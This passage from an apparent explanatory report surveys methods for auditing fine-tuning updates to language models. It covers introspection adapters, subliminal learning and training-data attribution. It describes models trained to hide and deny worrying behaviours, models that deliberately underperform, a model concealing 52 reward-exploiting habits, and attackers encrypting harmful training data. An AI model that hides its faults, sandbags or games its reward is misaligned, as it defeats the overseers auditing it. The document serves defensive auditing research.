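But the skill was very narrow. On models fine-tuned on news stories, the adapter trained to name topics scored 1.25 with Qwen3-4B, whereas one trained to summarise news scored 4.22. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, and these failed on all 100 test cases with each of five models. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only for one password and stores that password in scrambled form. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but the password is much harder to work out. An operator could learn in this way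 that an update contains a harmful behaviour without knowing which users will set it off.

The adapters also had mixed success with updates that changed all the weights, the kind Cursor used to train Composer. They scored 4.58 with Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 with Qwen3-4B.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a model with 70 billion weights and trained the adapter on a much wider range of behaviours. They tested it on 56 models that had each learned one of 14 worrying behaviours and then learned to deny it. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

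The adapter also made models describe habits they didn't have. In one test, two models that deliberately underperformed said so in 33.0% of their responses, but models with other faults made the same claim in 15.8% of theirs. If one update in a hundred had this fault, a single such response would be correct only about 2% of the time. An auditor would need to ask many times and compare the rate with that of models known not to have the fault.

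Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) set a harder task in *Imprint Reader* by asking a question that gave no hint about the subject. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on about 17,000 updates, each teaching one fact or habit. For each new update, the trained copy wrote 100 descriptions. At least one description was right for 16% of the habits and 2% of the facts. Even then, an operator wouldn't know which of the 100 to believe.

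The trained copy may be more useful for checking a suspicion. It assigned the correct description about 13% more probability per token with the right update attached than with a different update of the same kind. Over 20 tokens, that makes the description about 12 times as probable.

### Fifty-two habits in one model

Two of these groups also tested a model that had been taught many things, which is closer to an update from a large user base. Its makers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what earns a high score in training, such as including chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to hide them. In the original exercise with a model of this kind, some research teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

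Kocher and colleagues' word list included terms related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but they could match the words to the beliefs because they already knew what the beliefs were. An auditor without that knowledge who saw "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, would know where to start looking but not what the model did with either. The list also depended on the reference text. Colour words appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, and one of the model's habits was to use colour words in Spanish answers.

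Shenoy and colleagues asked the same model 100 general questions. Its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours with their adapter and 2 without it. This is stronger evidence than a related word, because the answers had to state the behaviour. But none of them mentioned the aim behind all 52, which was to exploit the scoring system. An operator who removed those 16 behaviours one by one would leave the other 36 and the aim in place.

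### When the training data look harmless

A model can learn something from training data that contain no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Checking the data may therefore not reveal everything an update has taught a model, though it seems a sensible first step because the update itself is so hard to read.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trains on these numbers. Cats never appear in the numbers, but the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and writes things like "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small open model.

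They didn't find this effect when the teacher and student had different base models. This suggests that the numbers carry slight statistical traces of how the teacher computes its answers. Imitating the numbers can make a student more like the teacher in general if it started from the same weights, but not if it is a different model.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, the common way of training adapters. If that is right, a provider that trains all of a model's weights has less to worry about. The results with OpenAI's models can't settle the question because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

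Hidden traits pass only between models that share a base model, so text that people write themselves is an unlikely source of them. Training on feedback is riskier, because the answers that users vote on come from the model itself or a closely related one. Reusing a model's answers as training examples carries the same risk, and is how the habit of mentioning goblins spread in OpenAI's models. If subliminal learning works in that setting, a provider could remove every answer that mentions a goblin and still pass on the habit through the rest. It would be safer to exclude every answer written by a version known to be faulty, however harmless the answer looks, but the provider would need to have recorded which version wrote each one.

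An attacker can also disguise training data by encrypting them. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in code, using data that were either harmless or encrypted. Given five guesses per attempt, their adapter revealed in 57.8% of attempts that the models would answer harmful requests, but it did not reveal that they used a code. Minder and colleagues' method also revealed the preference for cats in a model trained on numbers, before GPT-5 had sent the model any prompts of its own. In both cases, inspecting the trained model exposed something that a person reading the data would probably have missed.

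### Tracing a fault to somebody's data

Once an operator has found a fault, the next step is to find the training examples that caused it. Influence functions estimate how a model's predictions would change if its developer retrained it without a given example. *Concept Influence* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole behaviour, estimating how much the behaviour would change if an example counted for more or less in training.

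A model with one weight, w, shows how the estimate works. Three users supply the answers 2, 0 and 1, and training minimises the average of ½(w − y)², where y is a user's answer. The best w is the average, 1. The estimated effect of removing one user is

change in w ≈ (1/n) × slope / curvature

where n is the number of users, the slope is w − y for that user, and the curvature is 1. For the user who answered 2, this gives (1/3) × (1 − 2) = −1/3. The true change is −1/2, because the average of the other two answers is 0.5. With a thousand users, the estimate would be within about 0.1% of the true change.

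The estimate is good here because the model is simple. In a large network, the curvature is the enormous table that made exact removal impractical, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. It also calls repeated retraining infeasible even for moderately sized models. If each retraining took an hour, leaving out 10,000 users one at a time would take more than a year of machine time.

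A high influence score can also mislead. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that an example may score highly because it resembles the model's answer in some way other than the behavior being investigated. If a model flatters somebody's poem, for instance, the top-scoring examples might contain poems but no flattery. The paper says earlier evaluations on language models' original training data didn't explicitly check for this.

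Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call finding the most influential training data a fundamental open problem. They briefly train the model towards and away from its answer, then measure which training examples it predicts better or worse. They report that their method outperforms earlier ones, but that doesn't make it accurate enough to justify deleting a particular person's data.

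The choice of method can also affect who is blamed for a fault. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever type supports their claim. For example, a provider could use a favourable result to blame users for a fault that came mostly from its own reward function.

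Without reliable tracing, a provider can still search its records for a planted claim, but a habit such as asking needless questions has no specific phrase to search for. If one account caused the habit, the provider could find it by repeated halving, as with Composer's checkpoints, but each test would require retraining without some users' data. With 10,000 users, this would take about 14 retrainings. If thousands of people each contributed a little, leaving out half of them would probably only weaken the habit, and the provider would have no particular user's data to remove.

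### A weight update compared with a page of text

Suppose an operator has 200 new lessons, stored both as notes in a shared memory and as an update to a model's weights. One person could read all the notes in an afternoon. For the update, current methods might produce some suggestive words, a few descriptions of what the model learned, several of them false, and a list of how its answers changed on the prompts the operator tried. These results could justify delaying a release, but finding no problems would be weak evidence that the update was safe.

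Reading the notes doesn't reveal everything they will do, either. The lab-test note in the hospital experiment was accurate and easy to understand, but it still led the agent to give another user a wrong answer. To find such effects, the operator has to run the system with and without a note and compare the answers, much as Kempf and colleagues compared two models. The operator can repeat this for each of the 200 notes and delete the one that causes the problem. If the lessons were mixed together in the weights, the same test would require up to 200 retrainings.
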